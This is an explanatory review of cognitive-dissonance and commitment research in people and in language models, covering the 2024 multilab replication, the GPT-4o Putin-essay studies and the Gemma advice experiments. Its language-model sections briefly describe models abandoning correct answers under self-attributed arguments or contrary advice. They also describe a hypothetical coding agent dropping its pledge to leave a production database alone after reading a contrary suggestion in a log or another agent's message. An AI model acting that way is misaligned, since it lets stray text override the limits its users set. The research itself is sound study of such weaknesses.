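Later experiments varied choice instead of payment. In the usual version of this design, called induced compliance, students write an essay supporting a policy they oppose, such as a rise in tuition fees. The experimenter tells some students to write it and reminds the others that they are free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that attitudes will move further towards the essay among students who were given a choice, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, as the others can.

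An experiment by Robert Croyle and Cooper in 1983 found this, with a very large effect (d = 2.40), but it had only 10 students in each group. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues modelled a much larger registered replication on it, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). Teams from 39 laboratories in 19 countries, working in 14 languages, recruited 4,898 students.

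Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic. According to the instructions, a university committee had enough arguments against the rise and now needed arguments in favour. Students in the free-choice condition told the experimenter they agreed to write and signed a form, then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies that a committee might look into. Most students had also reported their attitude to the policy at least a week before.

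After exclusions, 3,822 students remained. Most of those excluded had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be at the university the following year.

| Average rating | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, no reminder of choice | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
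| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The manipulation worked. Students who could refuse felt considerably freer than those who were simply given the instruction (d = 0.77). But their attitudes were no closer to the position in the essay. The difference was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.04), which rules out anything close to the averages of 0.51 and 0.81 in earlier meta-analyses. The planned sample was large enough to make detecting an effect as small as 0.2 very likely.

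Vaidis and colleagues also checked a practice that might have produced false positives in the past. Researchers have traditionally excluded students who refuse to write the essay or who argue against the policy anyway. Those students tend to have the strongest opinions, so excluding them leaves a group that is easier to persuade. Such students made up 11% of the free-choice condition and 6% of the other essay condition. In this study, though, excluding them made almost no difference, and the effect of choice was still only 0.015.

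Lehr and colleagues have since reported that the language model GPT-4o shifts its stated attitude more after an essay it ostensibly chose to write (restated in *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). This makes the model look more like the textbook account of people than these students did.

Students who argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26), whether or not they had a choice. They still opposed paying more, with an average rating of about 2.6 out of 9, but slightly less than before. All three groups had become more favourable since the earlier survey, and arguing for the policy roughly doubled that shift.

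The reason the essay worked is less clear. Inconsistency is one possibility, and students who wrote against their own views reported more discomfort and a stronger sense of conflict. If they had changed their attitudes to relieve these feelings, controlling for the feelings should have reduced the essay's effect, but it increased the effect. Within the free-choice essay group, the students who felt most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the policy. This could mean that people who hate higher fees dislike writing in favour of them and are also hard to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of feelings.

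The students may also have persuaded themselves. They spent several minutes thinking of reasons for a fee increase, perhaps for the first time, and some of the reasons may have been good. Self-persuasion requires no discomfort or wish to be consistent. The study had no comparison group that read another student's arguments for the increase. If those readers had shifted as much as the writers, the arguments alone would have explained the result. Without such a group, the study's d of 0.26 can't be credited to consistency with one's own words.

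### The dispute over free choice

Two commentaries defended the older findings. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who got no reminder of their choice still rated their freedom at 4.44, near the middle of the scale. Perhaps they also felt free enough to experience dissonance. If so, the study compared two groups that both experienced it. The objection is reasonable, especially since consent forms now tell every participant that taking part is voluntary, which was less common in the 1960s.

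Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data according to how free each student reported feeling. Among students who wrote for the policy, only those who felt they had a high degree of choice shifted their attitudes towards the essay's position. Pauer and colleagues took this as support for the original theory.

Sleegers and colleagues replied that perceived choice in the comparison group was indeed higher than usual. But among 61 earlier studies they found nine in which it was higher still, and researchers had even so interpreted the results of those nine as support for dissonance. The reanalysis relied on how free students felt, which nobody had assigned at random. A student who strongly objects to higher fees may feel less free while writing in favour of them, and may also be less likely to change her mind. This would produce the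 same pattern without any effect of choice. Dissonance theory also does not explain why the relationship was reversed among students who wrote the neutral essay.

The randomized part of the experiment gives a better estimate. Reminding students of their choice raised their sense of freedom by about 2 points. The upper end of the interval for the effect on attitudes, 0.04, is about 0.08 points on the nine-point scale. If the relationship is linear, each extra point of felt freedom changed attitudes by at most about 0.04 points, which is negligible. The Harmon-Joneses' objection could still hold only if there is a threshold of felt freedom that nearly everyone had already passed. That seems unlikely, because ratings of freedom varied widely in the group without a reminder, and many of these students must have felt they had little choice.

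The Harmon-Joneses also raised practical objections, including that the essays were too long and that students blamed their discomfort on the pandemic. Sleegers and colleagues replied that the students wrote for no more than five minutes, and that a distraction strong enough to remove the effect of choice should also have removed the effect of the essay. Another objection was that a short filler task before the essay might have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answered that, if so, dissonance would hardly ever occur in everyday life, because people are almost always in the middle of something.

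A third commentary, by Wilson Cyrus-Lai, Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann, is closer to the replicators' view. They noted that failed replications tend to give similar results from one site to the next, and that researchers' publication records don't predict who succeeds. Those patterns weigh against two explanations that defenders of an original finding often give when a large replication fails: that the effect depends on the setting, and that the new teams lacked expertise. In this replication, too, the effects did not differ significantly between laboratories, several of which had found the dissonance effect before.

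Sleegers and colleagues accept that their study doesn't disprove dissonance theory, because it tested only one method. But the earlier evidence that choice has an effect is weak. They found 104 earlier studies of the essay task, which averaged about 17 people per condition, and none was preregistered. With groups that small, selective publication could produce an average close to the published 0.81 even if the true effect were much smaller or zero. Unless a large preregistered study finds an effect of choice, the best estimate for this method is close to zero.

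### When choosing seems to change a preference

The free-choice study, another classic method in dissonance research, has a problem that larger samples can't fix. Jack Brehm introduced the method in 1956. Women rated several household appliances, chose one of two as a gift and then rated them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one, a pattern known as "spreading". Brehm proposed that giving up an attractive item creates dissonance, which people reduce by exaggerating the difference between the two options.

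In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman really likes a toaster at 7 and a coffee maker at 5, but her ratings vary a little and she first gives both a 6. When she has to choose, she takes the toaster because she prefers it. Her second ratings are likely to be nearer to 7 and 5. The toaster's rating then seems to have risen and the coffee maker's to have fallen because of the choice, although she likes both as much as before.

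Errors of this kind don't cancel out over many people, because the choice reveals which item each person really prefers. Suppose that true liking varies between items with a standard deviation of τ, that each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of σ, and that both follow a bell curve. If two items get the same first rating and people always choose the one they truly prefer, the expected spread without any change in preferences is:

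expected spread = 0.80 × √(2τ²σ² ÷ (τ² + σ²))

The spread here is the rise in the chosen item's rating plus the fall in the rejected item's rating. If τ and σ are both 1 point, the spread is 0.80 points. It is zero only if the ratings contain no error (σ = 0) or people truly like all the items equally (τ = 0). A bigger sample would give a more precise estimate of the same 0.80 points, which a researcher could easily mistake for strong evidence of attitude change.

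The remedy is to have some participants rate the items twice before they choose. Their choice can't have influenced ratings they have already given, so any spreading in this group must come from the measurement. Chen and Risen did find spreading in this group. To measure the effect of choosing, researchers have to subtract it from the spreading among people who rated the items, chose, and then rated them again. Most of the classic studies had no group that rated twice before choosing.

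Earlier free-choice studies suggested that people who define themselves through their relationships rationalize their choices less than people who see themselves as independent. Because of doubts about the free-choice method, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to look for cultural differences in the 2024 essay data instead, using 3,822 participants from 18 countries.

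Keise Izuma and Kou Murayama reported in a 2013 review that studies with the right comparison group still tend to find some spreading. Choosing something probably does make people like it a little more. Studies without that comparison group can't show how large the effect is, because some of the spreading may have existed before people chose.

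## How language models treat their own earlier words

The 2024 replication couldn't show whether students who argued for higher fees became slightly more favourable to them because the arguments were their own or because the arguments were in front of them. With a language model, a researcher can separate these explanations by measuring a content effect and an authorship effect:

content effect = result with someone else's text − result with no text

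authorship effect = result with the model's own text − result with the same text from someone else

Suppose a coding agent leaves the production database alone in 70 of 100 runs when nothing in its context mentions the database. That rises to 85 runs when the context includes another agent's message saying "I will not touch the production database", and to 88 when the coding agent wrote that sentence itself in an earlier message. The content effect is 15 percentage points (85 − 70) and the authorship effect is 3 (88 − 85).

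A text can count as a model's own because the model generated it, because it carries the assistant role that marks the model's side of a conversation, or because the prompt says "you wrote this". These usually occur together, but an experimenter can vary each separately, and one may have an effect that the others don't.

It is also hard to attribute text to someone else in a neutral way. If a user pastes in an essay praising a politician, the model may take the essay as a sign of the user's own views and answer accordingly. That would make the content effect look larger and the authorship effect look smaller.

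### Essays about Putin

The best-known experiment uses the essay task from dissonance research. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, in the same conversation, they told the model that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point questions, such as how good a leader he is. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its "broad knowledge of Putin and the world".

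The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. Compared with the neutral essay, a positive essay raised them by d = 2.2 and a negative one lowered them by d = 1.8. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by d = 3.8.

Lehr and colleagues' claim that these effects are larger than those in people is misleading, because d depends on how much ratings vary within each group. Students' ratings vary widely because they hold very different opinions about tuition fees. Fifty runs of one model on one prompt mostly give similar ratings, so even a moderate shift produces a large d.

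The second experiment, with 900 conversations, tested whether choice matters. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one kind and would find the other kind more useful. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Average rating of Putin | Told which essay to write | Offered a choice |
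|---|---|---|
| After a positive essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After a neutral essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After a negative essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between positive and negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as d | 3.2 | 4.2 |

About three-quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be what they call a context window effect, in which positive text about Putin makes further positive text more likely. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), Lehr said that such an effect "does make sense" given how models predict text, but doesn't explain why the shift was larger when the model had a choice.

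Their argument for something more depends on the remaining quarter. They had predicted that choice would make no difference, since an essay is equally positive whether or not the model chose to write it. Because choice did matter, they concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, though they say this implies neither consciousness nor free will.

Lehr and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's ratings moved further when it had a choice because it then wrote better essays. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate 600 of the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for Claude's ratings barely reduced the effect of choice.

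Choice also appeared to shift ratings more after positive essays (d = 0.98) than after negative ones (d = 0.25). According to Lehr and colleagues, offering a choice raised ratings of Putin slightly whatever the essay, which added to the shift after positive essays and hid part of it after negative ones. The table supports this explanation. Measured from the neutral essay in the same column, choice increased the effect of a positive essay by 0.29 and of a negative essay by 0.27.

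But this explanation creates a difficulty of its own. If offering a choice makes GPT-4o rate Putin higher after an essay about the bell curve, where there is nothing to be consistent with, then the wording of the offer affects ratings for reasons unrelated to consistency. (The rise after neutral essays was only 0.1 and could be chance.)

### The objection and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disputed both parts of the argument in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They pointed out that everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in its context, including any offer of choice, so a "context window effect" isn't an alternative to other explanations. Small changes to a prompt, even to its formatting, can change a model's output a great deal, and they saw no evidence that the choice effect was different from the effects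 of these changes.

They also repeated the first Putin experiment three times, with GPT-4o writing the essay in some conversations and the user's message supplying it in others. One repeat used the chat interface, one used the API, and one put the whole exchange into a single message, with a tag attributing the essay to the model or to the user. The ratings shifted towards the essay in every version, whoever had written it.

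This is good evidence that an essay's content can change GPT-4o's ratings even when GPT-4o didn't write the essay and doesn't appear to have written it. But authorship could have an additional effect. Ruling that out would require showing that both kinds of essay shift the ratings by the same amount. Cummins and colleagues also didn't repeat the second experiment, so they have an argument against the choice effect but no new data on it.

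Lehr and colleagues replied with new data that they say invalidate the claim about evidence. They also rejected the charge of treating the model as human, because they had written in their original paper that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and is not sentient.

Nine hundred conversations show beyond reasonable doubt that the "choice" and "no choice" prompts lead to different ratings. They don't show that choice is the reason, because the prompts also differ in other ways, such as the explanation of why one essay would be more useful. A better test would use dozens of wordings for each condition. It would also offer the model the choice and then have the user supply the essay. If the offer still increased the shift in ratings, that increase would have nothing to do with the model acting on its own choice.

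Even if the choice effect is robust, GPT-4o may simply have learned it from the writing of psychologists, who have for decades described people changing their minds after freely agreeing to argue for something. Lehr and colleagues also think the model is most likely mimicking people, although they had seen no obvious reason to expect language to carry this pattern as it carries human biases. However, students in the 2024 replication showed no effect of choice, so if GPT-4o is imitating people here, it may be imitating written descriptions of them rather than their actual behavior.

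### An answer the model can see

A bare answer such as "b" is a better place to look for an authorship effect than an essay, because an essay gives reasons that could influence any reader. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with two possible answers, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a particular city. They then gave the model advice and asked for a final answer. In half of the trials, the model could see its first answer in the conversation, and in the other half, the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

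This can't be done with people, who remember what they have just said. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b" instead of asking for it, which would have left a statement of confidence in the conversation.

The researchers attributed the advice to another language model, which they had invented and given a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. They chose whether the advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was missing. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, changed its answer.

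| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Advice disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| No advice | 0% | about 12% |
| Advice agreed | 0% | near 0% |
| All trials | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| All trials, first answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The 12% follows from the other figures in its column. It is roughly how often the model gives a different answer only because its output varies from run to run. When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer.

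Sticking to an answer can be reasonable, but the model also became overconfident when it could see its earlier answer. When that answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Showing the answer made its confidence 21 percentage points too high, although this gave it no new information about the city.

When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size, seeing that answer made no significant difference (last row of the table). By the definitions above, the content effect was therefore about zero, and nearly all of the 19-point reduction in changes was an authorship effect.

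Kumaran and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. One was that the model copied its earlier answer without using the question again. They gave it a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it must have used the question. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, including some where the advice had also supported that answer.

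The other possibility was that text in the context outweighs facts stored in the model's weights. A test of this used 400 invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also stuck to visible answers more than hidden ones. It is less clear that the authorship effect reflects a drive for self-consistency, as Kumaran and colleagues call it. The model may treat its own answer as a sign of what it knows, and give little weight to an answer from another source whose accuracy the prompt doesn't mention. This would also produce an authorship effect, but through a judgement about reliability (a poor one, given the overconfidence) rather than a tendency to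 be consistent for its own sake.

### When advice contradicts the answer

The same experiments found an opposite tendency. Gemma gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. If the adviser has accuracy *a* and disagrees, the odds that the first answer is correct should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − a) ÷ a

If a model is 80% sure of its answer, its odds are 4 to 1. When an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall to 4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7 to 1. That is a confidence of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.6 times as far as it should have on average. If that ratio held in this example, its confidence would drop to about 37% and it would switch.

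It follows from the formula that a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far too readily:

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if its confidence is below | Usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser is right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two options. Gemma still usually followed the advice unless it was at least 77% confident in its own answer.

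Gemma weighted agreeing advice almost correctly, at 1.1 times the right amount. This is some evidence against Kumaran and colleagues' suggestion that training on human feedback may have taught models to defer to others, because a model that simply defers should overweight agreeing advice too.

When Gemma could see its answer and the advice disagreed, the two biases partly cancelled out, leaving it about 9 points overconfident. It still switched answers in 39.2% of these trials. Gemma therefore kept a visible answer when nothing challenged it, but often abandoned it after a single contrary message. If agents behave similarly, a coding agent that says it won't touch the database could keep to that until it reads a contrary suggestion in a log file or a message from another agent.

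### Arguments labelled as the model's own

In Kumaran's experiments, authorship made a model less likely to change its answer. But a model can become more likely to change its answer when words that seem to be its own contradict what it has just said. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each model then answered each question normally in a new session. If it was right, it read the argument it had written for a wrong option and answered again.

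Half of the time the argument had no stated source, and the other half it came with a note that the model had produced it in an earlier session when asked the same question. Nothing else changed, so any difference between the two conditions comes from the note.

| Model | No source given | "Produced by you" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
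| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | +7.1 |

The table shows how often each model gave up its correct answer. Every model did so more often with the note, although the differences for Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B were tiny. Llama 3.1 8B already gave up its correct answer almost every time without the note, so its rate could barely rise. The note had a much smaller effect on the largest Qwen model than on the smaller ones.

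Most of the changed answers occurred without the note, so the argument, or the prompt's remark that it supported another choice, mattered more than the claim about who wrote it. Across both conditions, models gave up an average of 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes, where it is easier to make a plausible case for a wrong answer.

Having actually written an argument made little difference if the model wasn't told it had. In a further test without the note, the longest arguments changed 50.2% of answers when the model had written them itself and 48.6% when another model had. Results varied by model, and Qwen3.5-4B was about 10 percentage points more likely to change its answer in response to its own arguments than to another model's.

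Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that the note appeals to self-consistency. But the model had also just given the correct answer, so whichever answer it chose next, it would contradict something it had supposedly said. The note may work simply as information. A person who learns that she argued for the other answer yesterday has some reason to doubt today's, especially if nobody mentions that she was told to argue for it. The note to the model also didn't mention that the researchers had ordered it to defend a wrong answer.

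These tests used only multiple-choice questions with a single challenge, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off. A model that can work through the question again might rely less on a claim about what it said earlier.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models may judge their own actions more leniently than the same actions presented neutrally. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite research in which invented earlier statements influenced what a model did later. This suggests that small agreements early in a conversation can make a model more compliant afterwards.

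### Actors built to follow a theory

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave a language model explicit steps based on each psychological theory and checked whether the classic effects appeared. The model, Gemma 2, played invented people in simulated experiments. Before each action, a program made the model answer a series of questions about the character it was playing, then added the answers to the text the model used to choose the action.

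The Festinger actor listed its character's attitudes and beliefs and looked for conflicts among them or between them and what the character was doing. If it found a serious conflict, it wrote down three ways to resolve it, picked the most plausible and stored that one in memory. The Aronson actor did the same, but only for conflicts that threatened the character's view of herself as moral or competent. The Bem actor asked what kind of person the character was, what kind of situation this was, and what such a person would do in it. A fourth actor, called Minimal, had none of these steps.

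One experiment repeated the peg-turning study with payments of $5 and $200 instead of $1 and $20. In another, an experimenter told the character she would have to eat a dead earthworm, left her to wait for ten minutes, and then gave her the option of measuring it instead. In the original 1975 study, most people given this option still ate the worm, apparently because they had got used to the idea. The researchers ran each actor 50 times per condition.

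| | Enjoyment of the task, $5 lie | Enjoyment, $200 lie | Enjoyment, no lie | Ate the worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original studies | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 | 80% |
| Festinger actor | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 60% |
| Aronson actor | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 | 78% |
| Bem actor | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 | 86% |
| Minimal actor | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 0% |

All three theory-based actors reported enjoying the task more after lying for $5 than after lying for $200, the same pattern the students had shown with smaller sums. The Minimal actor didn't show this pattern, and it also never ate the worm. In a third experiment, the actors chose between household items. After a hard choice, the theory-based actors raised their ratings of what they had chosen by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while the Minimal actor raised its ratings by only 0.2.

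The Minimal actor rated the peg-turning task at 1.15 or more after telling someone it was enjoyable, and at 0.40 when it hadn't. With standard errors of about 0.13, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so Matyas and colleagues' claim that the Minimal actor showed no attitude change in any condition is too strong. The gap could be an effect of the lie's content, like the one in the Putin experiment, or an effect of being paid. The Minimal actor did not show the theories' characteristic pattern, in which a smaller payment leads to a larger change.

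The other actors showed the pattern only after the researchers made extensive adjustments by hand. In early runs, some characters treated peg-turning as meditation and didn't find it boring, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it "tedious and somewhat boring". Others agreed to lie because the experimenter seemed stressed, whatever the payment, so the researchers repeatedly emphasized how small or large the sum was. Characters objected to eating the worm on grounds of animal welfare or research ethics, or saw it as an adventure. In the household-items study, the researchers had to add a memory that the character had no ethical concerns about taking part.

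The team kept testing and adjusting the experiments until the three theory-based actors reproduced the known results, so the results are weak evidence for the theories. They show only that some adjustment could produce the effects. The comparison with the Minimal actor is also weak evidence, because the team didn't adjust the experiments to produce an effect in that actor.

The Festinger actor's prompt also included part of the expected result, that people usually rationalize what they have done and rarely reverse it. An actor that follows this prompt will rationalize, so its behavior is weak evidence about why people do.

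Matyas and colleagues claim only "mechanistic sufficiency", meaning that each set of steps can produce the effects under suitable conditions. The adjustments show how much the classic experiments depend on participants finding the task dull, trusting the experimenter and caring about the money. But because all three theories reproduced the effects, the simulations can't show which is right. To find out, the researchers would have to fix every setting in advance and then see which actor best predicts an experiment they haven't used for tuning.

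## Public commitments and promises among people

In the low-ball experiments, people who had agreed to a deal accepted a worse version only when the same person presented both, which suggests that they felt they owed that person something. Other people can hold someone to an intention in several ways. Suppose a man decides to stop smoking. If he tells his colleagues, he can expect their disapproval when they see him with a cigarette. If he will work with them for years, his reputation is also at stake, because they may not rely on him in future. If he promises his daughter, he may feel a duty to her even if she would never find out that he smoked. If he signs a contract that fines him for smoking, he loses money whether or not anyone disapproves.

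Isenberg and Brauer write in their encyclopedia entry *Commitment and Consistency* that public commitments produce more compliance than private ones because people are more accountable for them. The evidence for this is less clear than the usual advice suggests.

### Answers on paper

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) reports a classic experiment on commitment. In it, 101 students did an easy task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch, judging which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student made 36 judgments, and in 24 of them the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. The other participants were working for the experimenters or, in an anonymous version with partitions, were simulated by lights on a panel.

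Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others thought. The table shows how many times out of 24 the average student went along with the wrong answer.

| | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing down | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased each answer | 3.90 | – |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and kept it | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed the sheet and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

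Writing on a sheet cut these errors by between 64% and 77%. It is much less clear that an audience helped, since students who signed their sheets and gave them to the experimenter did no better than students who threw theirs away.

Only the pad was plainly private, and writing on it cut errors by about a third. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with unsigned sheets felt that others could see their answers. If so, an audience, even an imagined one, explains why the sheets worked better than the pad. But the sheets also kept students' earlier answers in view, so they could see how often they had given way. The experiment can't separate the effect of this lasting record from that of an audience, and it had only 11 to 13 people in each group. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma with a similar design, and the model also gave way to contrary advice less often when it could see its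 first answer.

An audience can also pull people away from their own judgment. In another anonymous condition, Deutsch and Gerard told students that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Nobody wrote anything down, and students went along with an average of 12.47 wrong answers, about twice as many as without the prize. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling obligated to the other members, although each wrong answer made the group less likely to win.

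### Pledges to save energy

A household that pledges to use less electricity has to keep it up for months, whereas the students with the sheets had to stand by a judgment for a few seconds and could see that it was right. Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) reviewed experiments on such pledges in *Commitment and Behavior Change* and pooled the results in a meta-analysis. Commitments tended to change environmental behaviour, but Lokhorst and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

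The effect of a pledge is hard to isolate because campaigns usually combine it with something else, such as information, feedback on energy use, a sticker or a small gift. In one hotel experiment, guests who promised at check-in to reuse their towels, and who wore a lapel pin to show it, reused about 25% more towels. The pin is a reminder to the guest as well as a signal to others, so the increase can't be credited to the promise alone. To measure the effect of the promise, researchers have to give some guests only the pin and ask others only for the promise.

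Self-selection is another problem, as it is in research on the question-behaviour effect, so a trial's results have to include everyone who was asked to sign, even those who refused.

### When being noticed reduces effort

Telling others about an intention may even make people do less to carry it out. *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) tested this in four experiments with students in Germany. All four concerned "identity goals", such as becoming a lawyer or a psychologist, which a person can pursue in many ways and never quite finishes.

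In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' intentions, supposedly to check that they had understood the instructions. She told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and she would discard it. A week later, students whose intentions she had ignored reported acting on them on an average of 2.70 days, compared with 1.92 for those whose intentions she had read (d = 0.60).

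The second experiment measured behaviour directly. Thirty law students who intended to make the best use of opportunities to study law had up to 45 minutes to work on legal cases, plus time to finish the last one. They worked for 41.5 minutes if the experimenter had looked at their stated intention and 45.7 if she hadn't.

In the third, psychology students could watch up to 40 minutes of a recorded therapy session. Among those strongly committed to becoming clinical psychologists, students whose intention had been noticed watched 28 minutes, compared with 39 for those whose intention had gone unnoticed. Being noticed made no difference among less committed students.

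Gollwitzer and colleagues explain this with self-completion theory. Someone who wants to be a lawyer collects signs that she is one, such as a degree, a robe or a shelf of law reports. A sign counts for more when other people see it. An intention to read law journals can also be a sign, so when someone else notices it, she feels a little more like a lawyer and has less need to read the journals.

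The fourth experiment measured that feeling by having 24 law students mark how much they felt like a jurist, on a line under pictures of a judge that grew from small to large. Students who had told a group about their intentions scored 4.19, and those who had kept them private scored 3.10. This is the weakest of the four tests, because the private group rated landscapes while the other group talked about law, and a few minutes of talking about law might make anyone feel more like a jurist.

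All four samples were small, and the 11-minute gap in the third experiment comes from just 13 people. Even if the true effect were as large as 0.60, an experiment with 49 people would detect it only about half the time, so one would not expect all four studies of this size to find an effect.

Direct replications are hard to find. *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, a blog post by Glessmer (2025), describes a search for follow-up work that found related studies but no clear answer. In one, by Fanny Lalot and colleagues, people who saw themselves as green generally had stronger intentions to act green. The link disappeared among people who had already done a lot and had heard that most others shared their values. That fits the theory, but the finding is about intentions, not whether people carry them out. The evidence that making intentions public reduces effort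 still comes mainly from 168 students.

Even if the finding is right, it needn't conflict with the case for public pledges. The experimenter noticed the students' intentions, but the students hadn't promised her anything and she didn't depend on them. They got recognition with hardly any of the disapproval, duty or penalty that might have made them follow through. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear if people stated an exact standard that the audience could check, or added an if-then plan.

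### Why people keep promises to strangers

Economists have studied promises in games where players can earn more by breaking their word and nobody enforces it. In the game used in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or "roll", which gives B $10 and gives A a 5/6 chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. If A gets nothing, A therefore can't be sure that B took the $14. The players are anonymous and play only once, so they have little reason to worry about disapproval or reputation.

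When B could send A a written message beforehand, 67% of Bs chose to roll, compared with 44% when B couldn't. The effect size (d) is about 0.5, but with 87 pairs the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 43 points. Letting A write to B didn't help (39%), so a friendly note from the other player isn't enough. When staying out paid each player $7 instead of $5, messages from B raised the share who rolled from 25% to 49%.

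Across the two payoff versions, 79% of Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who sent no promise. This gap overstates the effect of promising, because Bs chose whether to promise, and those who meant to roll anyway had more reason to promise. The 23- and 24-point differences between games with and without messages are better estimates, because players didn't choose which game they were in.

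Fear of what the experimenters might think doesn't seem to explain the result either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to rule out the influence of outside observers, with results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

That leaves some kind of duty to A. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that it is guilt about disappointing A. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A gives to B's rolling, and let γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. A who trusts B expects $10 on average from a roll, so a B who keeps the money thinks A falls short by 10τ dollars. B's payoff from keeping it is then:

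payoff from not rolling = 14 − γ × 10τ

B rolls if keeping the money is worth less than the $10 from rolling, which requires γ × τ to be more than 0.4. A promise can lead B to roll by raising τ. In the $5 version, Bs' average estimate of what A expected was 46% without messages and 64% with them. For a B with γ = 0.75, keeping the money is worth $10.55 at 46% and $9.20 at 64%, so this B rolls only at 64%.

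As predicted, Bs who rolled believed more strongly than Bs who didn't that A expected it. But the causation could run the other way. A person who means to roll may assume that others can guess this. Perhaps people simply prefer to keep their word, and their beliefs about A follow from that.

Vanberg (2008) separated the two in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* Pairs of students exchanged messages, and the computer then picked one of them to choose between the same payoffs, now in euros. Before the choice, half of the deciders got a new partner. The decider knew about the switch and could read what somebody else had promised the new partner, but the partner didn't know about the switch. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected the same thing in either case. If deciders only wanted to avoid disappointing people, the switch shouldn't have mattered.

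Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time for a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else. Their estimates of what the partner expected were nearly the same in both cases (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1).

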